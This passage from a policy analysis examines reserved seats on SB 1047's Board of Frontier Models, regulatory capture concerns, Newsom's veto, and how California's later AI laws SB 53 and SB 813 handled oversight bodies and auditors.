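If all nine members had attended, and the four open-source, industry and academic members had opposed the change while the three risk experts supported it, the Senate Rules Committee's two appointees would have decided the vote. The change would have passed by five votes to four if both supported it, and failed if either opposed it. The four members could therefore have protected the open-weight developer with one more vote, but only if they agreed among themselves, and the two academics might well have disagreed.

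The open-source member might also have worked for that developer. Before the change the company was not regulated, so the job would not clearly have broken the financial-interest rule. But as the California Attorney General noted, state law bars officials from influencing decisions in which they have a financial interest, so the member would probably have had to withdraw. If everyone else voted, this would not have changed the result, because five votes are a majority of either eight or nine. But it would have removed the open-source member from the discussion that mattered most to open-source developers. If the change had passed, the member would have had to give up either the job or the seat.

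Whether a refusal amounted to capture would have depended on how dangerous models of this size were. If they were dangerous, companies that persuaded the Board to refuse would have weakened a necessary rule. If they were harmless, approval might have been the result of capture, since it would have burdened an open-weight competitor without benefiting the public.

### Evidence from AI policy and the privacy board

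Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and fewer worried that large companies would use strict rules against competitors. The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024 with specialists from government, universities and civil society, none of them then affiliated with a company that developed general-purpose AI. One interviewee described attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute thresholds, which are similar to the thresholds the Board would have voted on.

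Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Companies can do both without a seat. Influence over the Agency's drafts might have been worth more to a company than a vote on the Board. However, the interviewees were experts giving their opinions months before anyone proposed the Board, and most did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. The study did not compare boards with and without reserved seats.

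Birhane and colleagues looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. They counted 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate and knowledge or to get around existing law. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and the study does not measure the extent of capture. It supports the concern about academics' ties to companies better than it supports any conclusion about board seats.

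The privacy agency is a closer comparison because its board worked under nearly the same independence rules. In April 2025, Newsom wrote to the board urging it to cut back its draft rules on automated decisions. According to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*, he warned of "substantial costs" and mentioned that his office had been raising the issue with the agency's staff for a year. Soon afterwards, the board voted unanimously to weaken the rules. LAist reported that the agency's staff estimated the changes would reduce businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90 percent of the businesses originally covered.

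This does not prove that the board obeyed the Governor. Legislators and business groups had also pressed for changes, and one member, Alastair Mactaggart, had worried that aggressive rules would bring lawsuits the agency's small staff could not handle. Two leaders whom observers considered pro-consumer had recently left. Whether the result harmed the public is also disputed, because Newsom argued that the draft exceeded the agency's legal powers.

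Businesses won most of what they wanted from California's privacy board, which had no industry seat, so removing the industry seat from SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models would probably have done little to keep industry influence out. The Governor might have had even more influence over the Board of Frontier Models than over the privacy board, appointing five of nine members rather than two of five.

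## The veto, and such seats in California's later AI bills

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9, according to the official history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. In May, before the bill had a Board, the Senate had passed it by 32 to 1. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 members of the Assembly and 27 senators. The Senate's August majority was large enough, but the Assembly's was six votes short. The Legislature did not override the veto.

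### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and the computation used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted a law that was based on evidence about where AI was heading and could keep pace with it. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

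Newsom mentioned the Board once, in his summary of the bill, where he called it a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models". The final text gave the Board less power than that. None of his objections concerned the Board or its seats, and he did not mention open-source AI.

The Board was relevant to one of Governor Newsom's concerns. He called adaptability "critical", and the bill adapted mainly through yearly revisions of the compute thresholds, which the Board had to approve. But these revisions could not have met his central objection, because neither the Government Operations Agency nor the Board could have replaced a test of a model's size with a test of its use.

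TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener calling the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". The state would convene a group of AI experts and academics, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, to help it develop "workable guardrails". Academics would still advise on the rules, but without the two votes that SB 1047 would have given them.

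### SB 53: existing offices and no board

Newsom signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law assigns the state's work to existing offices. Companies and members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025). The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law every year, based on "multistakeholder input", technological developments and international standards.

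Unlike the Frontier Model Division, the department cannot change the law's thresholds itself. That power had led the Assembly privacy committee to propose a board. The department advises the Legislature on whether and how to change the law's definitions, according to an August 2026 Assembly Appropriations Committee analysis on CalMatters' page for a later bill, *SB 813*. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations, but only on incident reporting.

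The analyses collected there don't explain why SB 53 has no board. The most likely explanation is that a board would have had little to do, because SB 53 left its definitions to the Legislature and Wiener's requirement for yearly independent audits was removed before the bill passed.

No agency can extend the law to smaller models by regulation, which was one of open-weight developers' main fears in 2024. But these developers have no vote on what the Department recommends, and if they dislike a recommendation they have to persuade legislators.

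One body with appointed members did carry over from SB 1047. A May 2025 Senate analysis, included on CalMatters' page, describes SB 53 as setting up a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The consortium does not replace the Board, because it plans a computing service and makes no rules for developers.

### SB 813: a commission with business seats

Reserved seats returned in SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. Under its first version on AI, in March 2025, the Attorney General would designate private regulators, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to certify AI models as safe. Certification would protect developers from most lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

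The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. TechNet, a technology trade association, worried instead that the certifiers would leave out the industry's views. A coalition of advocacy groups doubted whether any organisation in the country could qualify, "other than perhaps the sponsor of this legislation", Fathom. McNerney weakened the legal protection, but the bill stalled in committee that May.

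On 5 January 2026 McNerney replaced the Attorney General's role with an eight-member AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would designate the private certifiers, now called independent verification organizations. The Governor would choose people who understand small AI businesses and frontier models, along with representatives of civil society, workers and research institutions. The other members would be an ethicist and two state officials.

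This version dealt with several weaknesses in SB 1047's Board. Members could not work for any company that developed or deployed AI, or own shares in an AI developer except through a fund. They could see everything that applicants submitted to the commission. They could not take a job with an independent verification organization for a year after leaving. The appointing official could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, whereas the Governor could have dismissed SB 1047's members at will. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

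The text of 16 June 2026 dropped all of these rules, including the ban on current industry employees, and required two of the commission's seven members to come from businesses that developed or deployed AI.

| | SB 1047's Board, final text of September 2024 | SB 813's commission, text of 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 | 7 |
| Open-source community | 1 | None |
| AI business | 1 from the AI industry | 2, one from a business with more than 100 workers and one from a business with fewer |
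| Academia | 2 with expertise in AI | 1 who has researched AI safety |
| Civil society and workers | None | 1 each |
| Other members | 3 risk experts; 2 with no stated field | Attorney General and president of the Board of Accountancy, or their designees |
| Chosen by the Governor | 5 | 5 |
| Limits on members' interests | No financial interest in a regulated entity; no outside instructions | None in the bill |
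| Main power | Approve or refuse the Agency's regulations and guidance | Write voluntary standards for auditing AI |

Business had 29 percent of the seats on this commission, compared with 11 percent for industry on SB 1047's Board. An employee of OpenAI or Google could have taken the first business seat without resigning or selling any shares, although California's general conflict-of-interest law would still have applied. The small-business seat offered some balance, since a start-up might resist standards that only a large company could afford to meet.

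An open-source developer who ran a company could have competed for either business seat, and an advocate for open-source AI might have qualified for the civil society seat. A volunteer who maintained a model without a company's backing did not clearly qualify for any seat. The analyses do not explain why the open-source seat was missing. Open-source developers may have needed it less than in 2024, because SB 813 did not require audits and imposed no duties on people who released or fine-tuned models.

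The commission would have had more initiative than SB 1047's Board but less legal force. It would have written its own standards in two tiers, the lower testing whether an AI system met existing state law and the higher testing whether it went well beyond that law. The commission would also have set the criteria for independent verification organizations and the procedures for suspending an auditor.

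### Changing who appoints, then dropping the commission

Encode (formerly Encode Justice), a co-sponsor of SB 1047, objected to the Governor's control of the appointments. It asked that the Legislature choose "a meaningful share" of the members, so that no branch of government would have undue influence. McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly choose the civil society member and the Senate Rules Committee choose the workers' member. The 2 July text also replaced the president of the Board of Accountancy with an accountant chosen by the Governor.

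The Governor would therefore still have appointed four of the seven members: both business representatives, the academic and the accountant. The number is five in the August analysis, but the text lists four. Those four could have outvoted the other three. Encode's amendment would mainly have prevented a Governor from filling the civil society and workers' seats with sympathetic candidates.

Supporters valued the commission because it would be permanent. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that a standing body could update safety standards, whereas technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that used AI. To address this, the privacy committee suggested more staff, or working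 groups to draft standards for the commission to consider. The Chamber's objection applies less to SB 1047's Board, which would have dealt with one kind of model and would not have written the rules itself.

Two more objections appeared in the Appropriations Committee's analysis for a hearing on 5 August. The committee expected the bill to have ongoing costs of "tens of millions of dollars" for outside experts, new staff and offices. The commission would have sat in the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which had opened only on 1 July. The Department of Technology, which had no role in the bill, warned that the commission would duplicate the department's work under SB 53, and that the two bodies might give conflicting advice and consult the same people twice.

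The bill's 13 August text still included the commission. McNerney's amendments of 24 August removed it and gave a smaller set of tasks to the Government Operations Agency. The final law, Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, has no commission, according to the text on CalMatters' page.

None of the legislative analyses on that page explains why McNerney dropped it. The Senate's last analysis mentions only that the Assembly's amendments changed the responsibilities of the Agency and the verification organizations. Cost and duplication are plausible reasons. Much of the estimated cost came from writing standards, and the August amendments removed that duty along with the commission. The work also moved to the Department of Technology's parent agency, where it would be easier to coordinate with SB 53. Concern about capture seems a less likely reason, because the analyses record no complaint about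 the two business seats.

The change coincided with a drop in recorded opposition. In July, TechNet and a regional business association had opposed the bill outright, and the Chamber had opposed it unless amended. The Senate's list of 30 August had one opponent, a trade association called the Business Software Alliance. The Assembly passed the bill that day by 67 to 6. No senator voted against the amendments, and LegiScan lists 37 votes in favour in one place and 39 in another.

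### What Newsom signed in 2026

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency, with working groups to gather stakeholders' views. McNerney said the law carried out a main recommendation of the expert panel on AI that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047.

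By 1 January 2028 the Agency must decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organization and when it can lose that status. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The law applies its conflict-of-interest rules to the assessors, while SB 1047 applied such rules to the members of a public board as well.

The law still guarantees some groups a place. The Agency's working groups must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts", a requirement McNerney added on the day he removed the commission. Requiring competitors may make it harder for one company to steer a group towards standards that suit only itself, but it would do less to stop large companies from agreeing on standards that suit them all or that smaller developers can't afford.

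No other group has a guaranteed place. The Agency consults a list of parties "as appropriate", including academics, start-ups, labour organisations and consumer groups. That list does not name the open-source community, though the Agency may consult any other stakeholder it considers relevant. The law does not specify how large the working groups are, who chooses their members or how they reach decisions. The groups advise the Agency and cannot block anything, but the Agency must report their findings to the Legislature.

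Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it requires the Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the law also sets standards for the auditors' independence. OpenAI supported both measures.

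SB 813 makes audits voluntary, but the standards the Agency identifies could still affect developers. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed those standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Business Software Alliance feared that companies would then be expected to have these voluntary audits. Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar complaint in 2024 about the guidelines planned for open-source models.
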